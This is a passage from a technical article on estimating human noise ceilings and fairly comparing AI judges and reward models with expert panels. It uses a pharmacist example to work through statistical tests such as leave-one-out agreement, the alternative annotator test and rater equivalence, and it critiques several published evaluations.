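An auditor with a real panel doesn't know q for each pair and must estimate it. The share of the panel that chose the panel's more popular answer is too high an estimate of q when the panel is small. Three pharmacists must split three to none or two to one, so the larger share is always at least two thirds. On contested pairs it averages 76%, although only 60% of the profession prefers the more popular answer.

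Averaging the larger share of votes over all pairs gives an upper estimate of the ceiling. This is the same as predicting each expert's choice from a majority that includes that expert's own vote. For a lower estimate, the auditor can predict each expert's choice from the majority of the other experts, giving half credit for ties. This prediction is less accurate than a perfect model's because a small group of experts will sometimes favour the less popular answer by chance.

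| Pharmacists on the panel | Lower estimate (scored expert excluded) | Upper estimate (scored expert included) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 70.0% | 85.0% |
| 5 | 73.8% | 82.2% |
| 10 | 75.8% | 79.9% |

The lower and upper estimates are expected values, and the true ceiling of 78% lies between them in every row. With three pharmacists, the lower estimate is no better than inter-expert agreement, because the majority vote of two colleagues, with ties broken by a coin toss, predicts the third pharmacist's choice no better than one colleague's vote does. The range narrows slowly because even a panel of ten often favours the less popular answer when pharmacists split 60 to 40 on a pair. Reznik and colleagues reported estimates of this kind, 85.9% and 88.1%.

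The two estimates are easy to confuse. *TASTE*, the study of AI-made graphics, reports a "leave-one-out" ceiling of 74.1% for five designers, but its formula divides the larger number of votes by five, so each designer's own vote still counts. On a three-to-two split, the formula gives 60%. If we leave out each designer's own vote, the three in the majority each face a tie among the other four, and the two in the minority each face a majority against them. With a tie counted as half, the average score is 30%.

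*TASTE* also warns that an accuracy above 78% on its data would be suspect and might mean that test labels had leaked into the training data. That warning is too strong when models are scored against the panel's majority. If designers in general split 70 to 30 on every pair, the formula would give about 74.6%, close to the reported figure, but a perfect model would match the majority of five designers on 83.7% of pairs.

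The pattern of votes can narrow the range further. With two or three experts per pair, the auditor can learn the average of d² from the votes but nothing more about how the splits are distributed, so even with unlimited pairs the auditor could place the pharmacists' ceiling only between 70% and 81.6%. With five experts, the proportions of unanimous, four-to-one and three-to-two votes also give the average of d⁴, which narrows the possible range to between 75.5% and 80.1%. It may therefore be worth recruiting two extra experts for some of the pairs, even if the auditor can't afford them for all.

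Those ranges ignore sampling error, which is substantial in a small audit. If two pharmacists judge 100 pairs and agree on 70, the 95% margin of error on their agreement is about 9 percentage points. The auditor should calculate margins of error for both the ceiling and the model's score, for example by repeatedly resampling the pairs and experts.

Reusing the same judgments on both sides of a comparison can produce much larger errors. Cumlin examined a reliability measure that compares the average ratings from half the raters with the average from all of them. On one speech dataset it gave 0.716, while the correlation between two separate halves was 0.297. Cumlin thinks the first figure is probably higher because the average from all raters includes the ratings from the half. Taken as reliabilities, these figures would imply correlation ceilings of 0.85 and 0.54, so a model with a correlation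 of 0.50 could look mediocre against the first ceiling or nearly perfect against the second.

Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, avoids this overlap by splitting each item's annotators into two groups, using one group's labels to estimate the ceiling and the other's to score the model. Inoshita also keeps separate ceilings for single-annotator and majority labels. For a single annotator, the highest possible accuracy on an item is the share of people who would choose its most common label, which extends max(q, 1 − q) to more than two options.

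Splitting the panel doesn't solve the problem of having few votes. In a public dataset of comments labelled for emotion, each comment had only 3.4 annotators on average. With seven emotion categories, the lowest possible error was estimated at 25.8% using the observed vote shares directly, and at 39.1% using a method designed for small samples. The classifier that Inoshita tested was wrong 38.8% of the time, which leaves 13 percentage points of room to improve under the first estimate but is already slightly below the supposed minimum under the second.

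Inoshita also tried to remove careless labels, which widened the range further. The estimated share of the classifier's errors that no model could avoid ran from 38% to 103%. Inoshita treats a figure above 100% as a warning that the ceiling is wrong or that test labels have leaked, and concludes only that at least about a third of the errors were unavoidable. Even that figure depends on what the auditor wants to know, because a model scored against real annotators can't avoid mismatches with their careless labels. Removing those labels therefore sets the ceiling higher than such a model could reach.

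### Reporting a score as a share of the ceiling

Once an auditor has a ceiling, it is tempting to divide the model's accuracy by it. Against a single pharmacist, Model A scores 72.4% and the ceiling is 78%, so Model A reaches 93% of the ceiling. But a coin toss would reach 64% of it, so much of that 93% requires no skill. It is more informative to subtract chance from both numbers first:

(72.4 − 50) / (78 − 50) = 80%

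On this scale, a coin toss scores 0% and a perfect model scores 100%. Model A achieved 80% of the possible gain over chance, and Model B, with an accuracy of 70%, achieved 71%.

Dividing by the ceiling does not remove the effect of the reference label:

| Reference label | Perfect model's accuracy | Model A's share of the possible gain | Model B's share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One expert at a time | 78.0% | 80% | 71% |
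| Majority of three experts | 84.2% | 78% | 72% |
| Majority of all experts | 100% | 62% | 80% |
| Only pairs on which three experts agree | 95.2% | 81% | 71% |

For the street images, the share of the ceiling was nearly the same for single and average ratings, because averaging reduced the noise without changing what the label measured. A majority vote also changes how much each error counts, so Model A's share falls and Model B's rises as the panel grows. The auditor still has to justify the choice of label and should name the label next to any normalised score.

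If the panel is large enough to tell clear pairs from contested ones, separate shares for each are more useful. On clear pairs, Model A achieves 90% of the possible gain over chance and Model B achieves 67%. On contested pairs, Model A achieves only 20% and Model B achieves 100%. These shares show where each model goes wrong, but estimating them for contested pairs takes a lot of data. The possible gain on those pairs is only 10 points, and a model's score against one pharmacist on 40 pairs has a standard error of about 8 points.

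If the auditor knew only that pharmacists agree on 70% of pairs, the ceiling would be uncertain, and Model A's share of the possible gain could be anything from 71% to 112%. The 112% comes from treating inter-expert agreement as the ceiling. Because a model can't achieve more than 100% of the possible gain, the true ceiling must be higher, unless Model A got its score by luck. It is safer to report the model's accuracy, chance agreement and the range of possible ceilings, and to give the share as a range.

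### Has a model "fully solved" street safety?

In *UrbanAlign*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a system that predicts which of two street photographs people will find safer, livelier or more boring, among other qualities. To estimate a human ceiling, they randomly split the people who had voted on each pair into two groups and checked how often the groups' majority labels matched. For safety, the groups matched 81.6% of the time, and the system matched the human label 81.8% of the time. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the safety category is "fully solved within the noise margin".

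Agreement between two halves of a panel has the same problem as agreement between two experts, because both labels contain noise. If the votes were all two-way choices, 81.6% agreement would mean that a perfect model could match one half's majority on up to 89.7% of pairs. It could score even higher against the full panel's majority.

The system's 81.8% also excludes pairs that people had labelled "equal", whereas the human figure probably includes them. The human figure's kappa of 0.674 implies chance agreement of about 44%. Random halves of the same panel should have similar label frequencies, so with only two labels chance agreement would be at least 50%. When Zhang and colleagues included "equal" pairs, the system's accuracy on safety was 76.9%, nearly five points below the human figure.

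Even without these problems, the test would be too small to support the claim. The 81.8% comes from 49 pairs, with a 95% interval from 69.4% to 91.8%, while the human figure comes from 1,950 pairs. Zhang and colleagues also report 81.6% accuracy on 260 pairs, which would have a margin of error of about 5 points. That estimate is more precise, but the system's true accuracy could still be several points below even the understated ceiling.

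Safety was also the system's best result out of six categories, so luck may have helped. In the other five, the system scored 9 to 18 points below the agreement between the two halves of the panel. Since that agreement probably understates the ceiling, the system may have more room to improve in those categories than Zhang and colleagues suggest.

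## How can the model be compared fairly with individual experts?

A fair comparison scores the model and the expert against the same reference label. Model A matches the majority of three pharmacists on 76.7% of answer pairs, while two pharmacists match each other on 70%. This gap of almost seven points does not show that Model A is better than a pharmacist, because a majority vote is easier to predict than one person's choice.

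### One reference label for both

An auditor with a single panel can get such a label by leaving out one expert at a time. If the panel has four pharmacists, the auditor sets the first one's choices aside, takes the majority vote of the other three, and scores both the model and the first pharmacist against it. The auditor then repeats this for each of the other pharmacists and averages the results.

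On a clear pair, a pharmacist picks the more popular answer 90% of the time, and the majority of the other three picks it 97.2% of the time. The pharmacist and that majority therefore agree with probability 0.9 × 0.972 + 0.1 × 0.028, or 87.8%. The same calculation gives 53.0% on contested pairs and 73.8% overall. Model A's lead over a pharmacist is therefore 2.8 points, less than half of what it first appeared to be.

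| Reference label | One pharmacist | Model A | Model B | Perfect model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One other pharmacist | 70.0% | 72.4% | 70.0% | 78.0% |
| Majority of three others | 73.8% | 76.7% | 74.8% | 84.2% |
| Majority of all pharmacists | 78.0% | 81.0% | 90.0% | 100% |

Only comparisons within the same row are fair, but the auditor still has to choose a row. Model B scores the same as a pharmacist in the first row and 12 points higher in the last. A pharmacist picks the less popular answer on about 22 pairs, 16 of them contested, and those 16 errors count in full only in the last row.

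The opposite mistake is to score an expert against a majority that includes her own vote, which makes her look too good. On a panel of three, a pharmacist scored this way would get 85.0%, more than the 84.2% that a perfect model would get against the same majority. Whenever her two colleagues split, her vote decides the label, so she is always marked correct.

In *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021) explicitly warn against comparing a classifier's correlation with the majority of all raters to one person's correlation with another. *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* makes this kind of comparison when it describes its automated judge's kappa with the annotators' majority as "higher than any human pair".

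The same paper also contains a nearly fair comparison. The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.698 with the average of all four annotators, while each annotator's correlation with the average of the other three was between 0.587 and 0.657. The judge's target was a little less noisy because it averaged one more person. If we treat the annotators' average kappa of 0.531 as the reliability of one annotator, we can use the Spearman-Brown formula to estimate that the judge's correlation with the average of three annotators would be about 0.68, still slightly higher than any annotator's.

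Even so, a judge can match people well on average and still favour one kind of answer. In one of the study's main comparisons, the judge rated images made from a short reference description 0.38 points higher, on a scale from 0 to 2, than images made from the generator's own reasoning. Two people who rated the same images put the difference at 0.03, with a standard error of 0.11, so *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* treats the two methods as equal.

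In *SciFigQual-Bench* (Deng, Xu and colleagues, 2026), people rated 1,200 figures from computer-science papers on a scale from 1 to 10. The best AI judge came within one point of the average rating on 93.4% of figures, while two raters came within one point of each other on 71.5%. Deng and colleagues correctly explain that these rates measure different things, and they decline to interpret the judge's results as superhuman caption checking. They also avoid calling the raters experts, because they did not collect the raters' credentials.

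Arithmetic supports their caution. Suppose raters make independent errors with a standard deviation of one point. The difference between two raters then has a standard deviation of 1.41 points (√2), but for the difference between one rater and the average of three others, it is only 1.15 (√(1 + 1/3)). A fourth rater who is no more accurate than the other three would therefore match their average more closely than they match one another.

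Most published figures scored near 8, which made the task easier still. Deng and colleagues found that giving every figure a score of 8.13 would come within one point of the raters' average for 87.9% of figures. This constant had an average error of 0.57 points, compared with 0.70 for a typical rater scored against the others. The two errors are measured against slightly different targets, but they show that a judge can have a smaller average error than individual people without looking at the figures. An audit should include a simple baseline like this one.

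### From the Williams index to "human-like" judges

The fair comparison in the first row of the table is much older than AI judges. In 1976 George Williams proposed an index for checking whether an outside rater agrees with a group as well as its members agree with each other:

Williams index = outsider's average agreement with each member / average agreement between two members

An index of 1 means the outsider agrees with the group as well as a typical member does. Model A's index is 72.4 / 70.0, or 1.03. Model B's is exactly 1, and a perfect model's is 1.11. In 1997 Vikram Chalana and Yongmin Kim adapted the index to medical images, where the outsider was a computer program that outlined structures and the group was experts who outlined the same structures by hand.

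The index treats the model and the experts equally because it scores each of them against one expert at a time. But raw agreement includes chance agreement, so a coin toss has an index of 0.71. With kappa in place of raw agreement, the coin toss falls to 0, Model A rises to 1.12 and a perfect model rises to 1.40. An index slightly above 1 can't be interpreted without a margin of error.

Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025), in *Judge's Verdict*, use a similar comparison to classify AI judges. Three annotators with relevant expertise rated 1,994 AI answers as matching a reference answer fully, partly or not at all. The researchers then tested 54 language models on the same task. They first kept the 36 models whose scores had a correlation of at least 0.80 with the annotators' average. For each of these they calculated:

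z = (model's average kappa with the annotators − annotators' average kappa with each other) / standard deviation of the annotators' kappas

The researchers call a model "human-like" if z is between −1 and 1, and "super-consistent" if z is above 1. They found 23 human-like models and four super-consistent ones.

The standard deviation is the weak part of this method because it comes from only three numbers, one for each pair of annotators. Even if these were independent draws from a normal distribution, a 95% interval for the true standard deviation would run from about half to six times the estimate. They are not independent, because each annotator belongs to two pairs.

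The published formula also divides by three, which works for describing these three pairs but underestimates how much annotator pairs vary in general. The usual formula for that estimate divides by two and gives a standard deviation 22% larger. Every z-score would then shrink, and one of the four super-consistent models would drop from 1.01 to 0.82 and become human-like. The counts also depend on the cut-off. Han and colleagues report 12 human-like and six super-consistent models with a cut-off of 0.5, and 29 human-like and no super-consistent models with a cut-off of 1.5.

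The numbers are also hard to reconcile. The annotators' reported average kappa is 0.801, yet six models with lower kappas have positive z-scores, including one with a kappa of 0.785 and a z-score of 0.14. The z-scores imply a human average of about 0.78. According to an appendix, the human baseline changes with the model in the group, but the formula uses only pairs of humans, whose agreement can't depend on the model.

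The labels "super-consistent" and "human-like" imply more than the test can establish. The four super-consistent models had kappas between 0.804 and 0.813, barely above the stated human average. The test did not have them judge the same answers twice, so it did not measure whether their own judgments were consistent. They may simply make fewer random errors than people, as a perfect model would. The "human-like" label becomes easier to earn as the annotators' kappas vary more, because a model only has to fall within one standard deviation of their average. Han and colleagues leave open whether super-consistent models are more reliable or are missing legitimate differences of opinion.

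### Interchangeability in medicine

Medical researchers have a more direct way to test whether a new method can replace an established one. The interchangeability tests that Nancy Obuchowski and others developed for medical imaging estimate how much more often doctors would disagree if one of them switched to the new method. Researchers choose the largest acceptable increase in advance, and they accept the new method only if the whole confidence interval for the increase lies within that margin.

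In the running example, two pharmacists disagree on 30% of pairs. If Model A replaces one of them, disagreement falls to 27.6%. With four pharmacists and 100 pairs, the 95% margin of error on this change is about 5 points, so the true change could plausibly be anything from 8 points less disagreement to 3 points more. Model A would pass if the hospital could accept 5 points more disagreement. But it wouldn't have shown that it agrees with pharmacists better than they agree with each other, because that range includes zero.

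A small audit often finds no significant difference between the model and the experts, but it may have been too small to detect one. An interchangeability test avoids the common error of treating that result as evidence of equivalence. It is harder to pass with little data, because a wide interval is more likely to extend beyond the margin.

### The alternative annotator test, step by step

In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) describe a test that combines a margin with leaving out one person at a time. It checks whether a researcher can justify using a language model instead of recruiting another annotator. The test needs at least three annotators, and Calderon et al. suggest using 50 to 100 items. It works equally well for a reward model's choices.

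**Alignment scores.** For each pair, the auditor removes one expert and calculates the fraction of the remaining experts who agree with the model and the fraction who agree with the removed expert. Suppose the model picks the left answer, the removed pharmacist picks the right one, and the other three pick left, left and right. The model's alignment score is 2/3 and the pharmacist's is 1/3. For numerical ratings, the score is based on the distance from the others' ratings.

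The model's advantage probability is the share of pairs on which its alignment score is at least as high as the removed expert's. The expert's advantage probability is the share on which the expert's score is at least as high as the model's. If both pick the same answer, their scores are equal and the pair counts for both. Against a pharmacist, Model A's advantage probability is 87.6% and the pharmacist's is 84.8%. These probabilities add up to more than 100% because the model and the pharmacist agree on 72.4% of pairs.

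Human judgments cost more than a model's, so the test subtracts an allowance, ε, from the expert's advantage probability before comparing it with the model's. The recommended values of ε are 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators such as trained students, and 0.1 for crowd workers.

**A paired test for each expert.** On each pair, the auditor records d = −1 if only the model gets credit, 1 if only the expert does, and 0 if both do. The test statistic for n pairs is:

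t = (average of d − ε) / (standard deviation of d / √n)

A strongly negative t is evidence that the model is better than the expert, or worse by less than the allowance. For Model A, the average of d is −0.028 and its standard deviation is 0.52. With 100 pairs and ε = 0.2, t is about −4.4, which is very strong evidence that Model A is either better than the pharmacist or worse by less than 0.2. With ε = 0, t is only −0.5, and a value at least that low would occur about 30% of the time even if Model A were no better than the pharmacist.

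Testing against several experts gives the model several chances to win by luck. The tests also depend on one another, because each expert helps judge the others. Calderon and colleagues therefore correct for this with the Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure, which limits the expected share of wins that are false. With four experts, the auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares them with 0.006, 0.012, 0.018 and 0.024. The auditor then finds the last p-value that is no larger than its threshold, and counts that test and all those before it as wins.

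The winning rate is the share of experts the model wins against, and the model passes if this is at least half. For comparing models, Calderon and colleagues recommend the average advantage probability instead, because the winning rate depends on ε and can take only a few values.

### What happened with expert panels

Calderon and colleagues applied the test to six language models from 2024 on ten datasets, three of them judged by experts. In LGBTeen, experts assessed emotional support that people and chatbots had offered to queer teenagers; in MT-Bench, they compared chatbot conversations; and in SummEval, they rated summaries of news articles.

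| Expert dataset | Experts | Average items per expert | GPT-4o's advantage probability | GPT-4o's winning rate | Models that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LGBTeen | 4 | 640 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 2 of 6 |
| MT-Bench | 3 | 82 | 0.77 | 0 | 0 of 6 |
| SummEval | 3 | 6,400 | 0.48 | 0 | 0 of 6 |

GPT-4o had the same advantage probability on LGBTeen and MT-Bench, yet it won against three of four experts on LGBTeen and none on MT-Bench. The MT-Bench experts had judged far fewer items, which probably explains part of the difference, so the failure there doesn't show that GPT-4o was a worse judge than the experts. It does qualify the earlier finding that GPT-4 agreed with MT-Bench experts at least as often as they agreed with each other, because a similar average was not enough to pass a formal test.

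The LGBTeen success was fragile. When the researchers lowered the allowance to 0.1, the best model failed no matter how many items they used. In a separate analysis with three experts and 100 items at a time, GPT-4o's average winning rate fell from 0.55 to 0.03 when they added four worked examples to its instructions, although the same change helped most other models.

The overall result also hid large differences between questions. The LGBTeen experts answered ten questions about each reply. All six models passed the question on sensitivity, only one or two passed each of five others, and none passed the remaining four. Calderon and colleagues note that the hard questions often required emotional intelligence or an understanding of context.

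### How easy is the test to pass?

For experts, an allowance of 0.2 is very generous. With four experts and two possible answers, the gap between the two advantage probabilities equals the gap between the model's and the expert's accuracy against the majority of the other three experts. A pharmacist scores 73.8% on this measure, so a model that scored 54%, when a coin toss scores 50%, could pass if the audit were large enough. With 400 pairs, a model ten points less accurate than a pharmacist would usually pass.

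The choice of ε can decide the result. Calderon and colleagues tried different values with four models and found that all four failed on every dataset but one when ε was below 0.05, and passed on nearly every dataset when it was above 0.3. Their advice also conflicts for a divided expert panel, since they recommend 0.2 for trusted experts but 0.1 or less when annotators agree poorly. Both recommendations could apply to the pharmacists, who are experts but have a kappa of only 0.40.

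An allowance for cost makes sense if a researcher is deciding whether to pay for more annotations. But it makes the test most lenient where human judgment is most expensive, which is often where mistakes matter most. A hospital could instead decide how much accuracy it would give up, and consider the savings separately. Calderon and colleagues themselves set ε to 0 for claims that a model outperforms people on questions with known answers. Without an allowance, Model A would need about 2,100 pairs to have an 80% chance of beating one given pharmacist, before the correction for several tests.

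Ties that count for both sides make the advantage probability look impressive:

| Judge compared with one of four pharmacists | Judge's advantage probability | Pharmacist's advantage probability |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 63.1% | 86.9% |
| Another pharmacist | 85.0% | 85.0% |
| Model A | 87.6% | 84.8% |
| Perfect model | 94.2% | 83.8% |
| Copy of the panel's majority vote | 100% | 82.2% |

A coin toss is "as good as or better than" a pharmacist on 63% of pairs. An auditor who reports a model's advantage probability should therefore also report the same figure for the expert or for another expert.

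Ties cancel out when the test subtracts one probability from the other, but they still help the model pass, because each tie adds a zero to the average of d and zero is within the allowance. Suppose the model and all the experts agree on 85% of pairs because those pairs are easy. Even if the model lost to the expert on all the remaining pairs, the average of d would be only 0.15, so the model would pass in a large enough audit.

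In SummEval, for example, experts gave 89% of summaries the top mark for factual consistency. Mistral, a small model that also gave mostly top marks, had the highest overall advantage probability on the dataset, although its correlation with the experts was only 0.12. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that a model that always gave the top mark for consistency would pass their test, and they propose giving more weight to items with rarer labels. Randomizing the answer order prevents this failure in a pairwise audit, but easy pairs can still hide errors on harder ones.

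Passing means less when the panel is small. With three experts, the model passes by beating any two of them. Each test compares the model with one particular expert, and an expert with unusual standards will be easy to beat. In MT-Bench, each comparison had only about two expert judgments, so removing one expert usually left just one as the reference.

Counting wins against each expert separately still has an advantage over comparing averages. Calderon and colleagues imagine a model that scores 70 on an exam and three people who score 80, 80 and 20. The model beats the human average of 60 but only one of the three people.

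The last row of the table illustrates a theorem in the paper. For choices between fixed labels, the best possible judge copies the majority vote of the whole panel and has an advantage probability of 100%. The proof is that this judge never loses to the removed expert. If she voted with the majority, they tie. If she didn't, removing her takes a vote from her side and none from the judge's, so the judge wins.

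The theorem is correct, but it defines the best judge by one panel's votes. The copy has an advantage over any real model because it includes the removed expert's vote. It also reproduces the panel's random errors. With four pharmacists and coin tosses for ties, it picks the answer most of the profession prefers on only 84.2% of pairs. A perfect model picks that answer every time but has a lower advantage probability, 94.2%. A model with an advantage probability close to 100% may therefore have had access to the panel's votes, and beating the experts in this way does not by itself show that a model is right.

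### How many experts is the model worth?

Beating one expert may not be enough if the alternative to the model is a panel. Resnick and colleagues therefore measure a model by its rater equivalence, the size of the smallest panel whose combined vote does at least as well as the model. They find this size from a power curve, which shows how a panel's score rises with the number of raters.

To draw the curve, the auditor holds back one expert as the reference, combines the votes of k others, and scores both the combined vote and the model against the reference. The auditor repeats this for many ways of dividing the panel. With a panel of five, the curve stops at k = 4 because one expert must always be the reference.

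| Pharmacists whose votes are combined | Majority vote matches another pharmacist | Average penalty for the best forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 0.61 |
| 2 | 70.0% | 0.57 |
| 3 | 73.8% | 0.55 |
| 5 | 75.0% | 0.52 |
| All | 78.0% | 0.46 |

Model A's score of 72.4% lies between the scores for two and three pharmacists. Linear interpolation makes it equivalent to about 2.6 pharmacists, or a panel with three members on about 62% of pairs and two on the rest. Model B is equivalent to exactly one pharmacist, and no finite panel scores as high as a perfect model.

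The figure of 2.6 depends on how the panel combines its votes. Two pharmacists who break ties with a coin toss are no more accurate than one, so a hospital could use one instead of two on the remaining 38% of pairs and get the same accuracy with an average of 2.25 pharmacists. Resnick and colleagues warn that a poor method of combining votes makes the model look better than it is.

Their preferred method turns the votes into a probability by estimating from the other pairs how often the next expert agrees after a given set of votes. In the running example, the next pharmacist chooses the left answer 70% of the time after one vote for it, 79% after two votes for it, and 50% after a split. A second vote therefore does help, because it shows how confident the panel should be.

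The last column of the table scores these probabilities with the logarithmic penalty used to train reward models, where lower is better. Resnick and colleagues proved that their method approaches the best possible score on this measure as the number of items grows. We need to know Model A's confidence to place it on this scale. If it gave its preferred answer a 72.4% probability on every pair, it would be as accurate as before but couldn't tell clear pairs from contested ones. Its average penalty would be 0.59, and it would be worth only about 1.6 pharmacists.

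The effect can be much larger on real data. Resnick and colleagues analysed a study in which people chose between pairs of images from Reddit, and asked how well the site's vote totals predicted their choices. With the preferred method, the vote totals predicted as well as a panel of 2.39 people. When the panel's forecast was simply the share of its members who chose each image, the figure rose to 11.41, because small panels' forecasts were badly overconfident. A panel of one, for instance, gave near certainty to the image its member chose.

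The models in the other two case studies varied widely. A classifier of personal attacks on Wikipedia was worth 4.24 raters before the researchers adjusted its probabilities to match observed frequencies, and 7.63 after. Its developers had estimated that it was worth three to five raters, but they used a different sample of comments and took the majority of ten raters as the reference. A classifier of news credibility was worth 0.48 of a rater, which means it did as well as asking one person about 48% of the stories and predicting the average for the rest.

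Rater equivalence is easy to understand but hard to estimate precisely, because the power curve flattens as the panel grows. Model A would be equivalent to 2.1 pharmacists if its accuracy were two points lower and to 4.5 if it were two points higher. For the Wikipedia classifier, Resnick and colleagues found a wide interval for the same reason, even though they had measured the scores precisely. An auditor should show the whole curve with margins of error, not just the final number.

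### Why the experts need resampling too

Most margins of error in this field come from resampling the items, so they reflect how the result might change with different answer pairs but not with different experts. Resnick and colleagues, for example, resample only the items to compute their error bars.

Suppose pharmacists differ in how often they agree with the model, with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points. The average over four pharmacists then has a standard error of at least 3 points (6 / √4), however many pairs they judge. If they judged thousands of pairs and an auditor resampled only the pairs, the auditor could report a tiny margin of error, but it would apply only to those four pharmacists. To draw conclusions about pharmacists in general, the auditor has to resample both the pharmacists and the pairs.

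The standard way to resample a panel is to draw experts at random with replacement, so the same person can appear more than once. With four experts, this happens in 91% of draws. When the auditor leaves out an expert, she must remove every copy of that expert, or the expert's own vote will remain in the reference label. Calderon and colleagues drew new sets of three annotators as well as new items in some analyses, but MT-Bench had only three experts to draw from. With so few, the auditor should also publish the model's result against each expert and recalculate the comparison with each expert dropped in turn. If dropping one pharmacist reverses the result, the auditor should add more pharmacists before adding more pairs.

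## What changes when the model learned from the crowd?

Model B agrees with a pharmacist exactly as often as another pharmacist does, but on ten pairs it scores higher an answer that nine pharmacists in ten would reject. A noise ceiling can't reveal this, because the auditor builds it from the experts' disagreements, and Model B learned its errors from the crowd.

### How ten reversals disappear into an average

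Model B matches a random pharmacist 90% of the time on the 50 clear pairs where the crowd and the profession prefer the same answer, and 10% of the time on the ten where they don't. On contested pairs it always picks the more popular answer, so it matches 60% of the time:

- Clear: 50 × 0.9 + 10 × 0.1 = 46 matches out of 60
- Contested: 40 × 0.6 = 24 matches out of 40

| | Clear pairs | Contested pairs | All pairs |
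|---|---|---|---|
| Model B and a pharmacist | 76.7% | 60% | 70% |
| Two pharmacists | 82% | 52% | 70% |
| Best possible model and a pharmacist | 90% | 60% | 78% |

Model B has 3.2 fewer matches than a second pharmacist on clear pairs and 3.2 more on contested ones, so their overall figures are identical.

Model B scores 8 points below the ceiling, which is the score of the best possible model. A single pharmacist also scores 8 points below it, but for a different reason. Each pharmacist picks the less popular answer on about six clear pairs. A colleague would repeat only about one in ten of those choices, so a vote among several pharmacists removes most of them. Adding more crowd annotators would not remove Model B's errors, because most of the crowd makes the same ones.

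### Sort with some experts and score with others

A real auditor doesn't know which pairs are clear and has to sort them by the experts' votes. If the same votes also score the model, the experts look too good on unanimous pairs, as they did in Elangovan and colleagues' results. They also look too bad on divided pairs, because when three pharmacists split two to one, a random two of them agree only a third of the time. Almost any model will therefore look worse than the experts on unanimous pairs and better on divided ones. This is the same pattern that should identify a model like Model B.

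The table compares this with a fair test, in which three pharmacists sort the pairs and other pharmacists provide the reference labels. Each figure is the average agreement with one pharmacist.

| | Same experts: unanimous | Same experts: divided | Other experts: unanimous | Other experts: divided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another pharmacist | 100% | 33.3% | 75.9% | 62.8% |
| Model A | 86.8% | 54.7% | 79.1% | 64.2% |
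| Model B | 82.0% | 55.3% | 73.3% | 66.0% |
| Perfect model | 95.2% | 56.9% | 83.9% | 70.8% |

When the same experts do both jobs, even a perfect model seems to do poorly on unanimous pairs. When different experts do each job, only Model B scores below a pharmacist on those pairs.

Model B's measured deficit is now 2.6 points, about half its true size on clear pairs, because about 11 of the 55 unanimous pairs are actually contested. A larger sorting panel would better separate clear pairs from contested ones. But detecting a gap this small could take thousands of pairs, so a small audit also needs evidence about where the model's errors come from.

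The fair test needs at least four experts, two to sort the pairs and two to compare with each other. With five, three can sort and two can score, and the auditor can average the results over all ten ways of dividing the panel.

### Do crowds and experts differ in a consistent direction?

Experts and lay judges sometimes prefer different creative writing. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) collected 150 pairs of short passages. For each pair, a writer with graduate training and an AI model each wrote a passage imitating the same well-known author. Three experts and five lay judges then compared the passages without knowing which was which. The expert majority preferred the human passage in 82.7% of cases, while lay judges tended to prefer the AI's. The two majorities must therefore have differed on at least about a third of the pairs.

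The groups also gave different reasons. Lay judges mostly mentioned flow, organization and clarity. Experts wrote about narrative voice, characters' inner lives, imagery and syntax. There is no correct answer, but a reward model trained on the lay judges' choices would probably learn a taste that most of these experts don't share.

An auditor can't assume that a gap measured on one model's answers will appear on the next model's. After Chakrabarty and Dhillon trained GPT-4o on individual authors' complete works, the experts preferred the AI's passages 62% of the time.

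*Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), a study of machine translation, found that crowd ratings correlated poorly with those of professional translators who had marked individual errors. The two sets of ratings also ranked the translation systems quite differently, and many automatic metrics did better than the crowd. But when professionals used simpler rating methods, they also missed the large gap between human and machine translation that error marking revealed. Part of what looks like expertise may therefore come from the rating method, so an audit should give the crowd and the experts the same instructions.

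### Experts and crowdworkers in MultiPref

Jha's analysis of MultiPref is the most direct comparison of crowdworkers and experts on chatbot answers. The dataset contains 10,461 pairs of answers from six AI models. Two crowdworkers and two experts judged each pair. The experts have graduate degrees in the relevant field, according to *ResponseRank* (2025), a paper on training reward models.

With ties counted as a third choice, the two experts on a pair disagree 50.1% of the time, so Jha focuses on the 2,885 pairs where the two experts agree with each other and the two crowdworkers also agree with each other. The experts' label differs from the crowdworkers' on 23.6% of these pairs. The two groups pick opposite winners on 9.2%, or about 265 pairs, and one group calls a tie on the other 14.4%. Jha calls the 9.2% a floor because unanimous pairs are probably easier.

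Including the other pairs requires a rule for labeling groups whose annotators disagree, and the choice of rule has a huge effect. In the table, "A, B, tie" means that when two annotators disagree, the group gets whichever of their labels comes first in that list.

| Rule | Groups' labels differ | Groups name opposite winners | AI models that change rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use only pairs on which both groups are unanimous | 23.6% | 9.2% | 0 of 6 |
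| Count every split as a tie | 41.2% | 2.5% | 0 of 6 |
| A, B, tie | 44.9% | 29.8% | 0 of 6 |
| B, tie, A | 36.6% | 9.4% | 0 of 6 |
| A, tie, B | 49.8% | 16.8% | 4 of 6 |

The first two rules count the same reversals, about 265, but one divides them by 2,885 pairs and the other by 10,461. The 29.8% results largely from its rule, which counts every split with at least one vote for A as a win for A.

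Even the 9.2% doesn't show that experts and crowdworkers have different standards. In the running example, two separate teams of two pharmacists would choose opposite winners on 10.9% of the pairs where each team is unanimous, even though all four pharmacists share a profession. Jha gives no such baseline for MultiPref. In a second dataset, MT-Bench, the researchers who built the benchmark and the experts they recruited chose opposite winners on 8.5% of 246 comparable items, though neither group consisted of crowdworkers.

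MultiPref's own labels could show whether experts and crowdworkers are interchangeable. If they are, the two experts should choose the same answer in a third of the pairs where the vote splits two to two. A clearly higher share would be evidence of a consistent difference between the groups.

### Why an unchanged ranking reassures little

Jha also ranked the six AI models by how often annotators preferred their answers. The order was the same with expert and crowd labels, but this was partly luck. Switching from one group to the other changed the models' win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points. The resulting change in the gap between two models had a standard deviation of 2.6 points. Two neighbouring models were only 0.8 points apart, so they had a 38% chance of swapping ranks.

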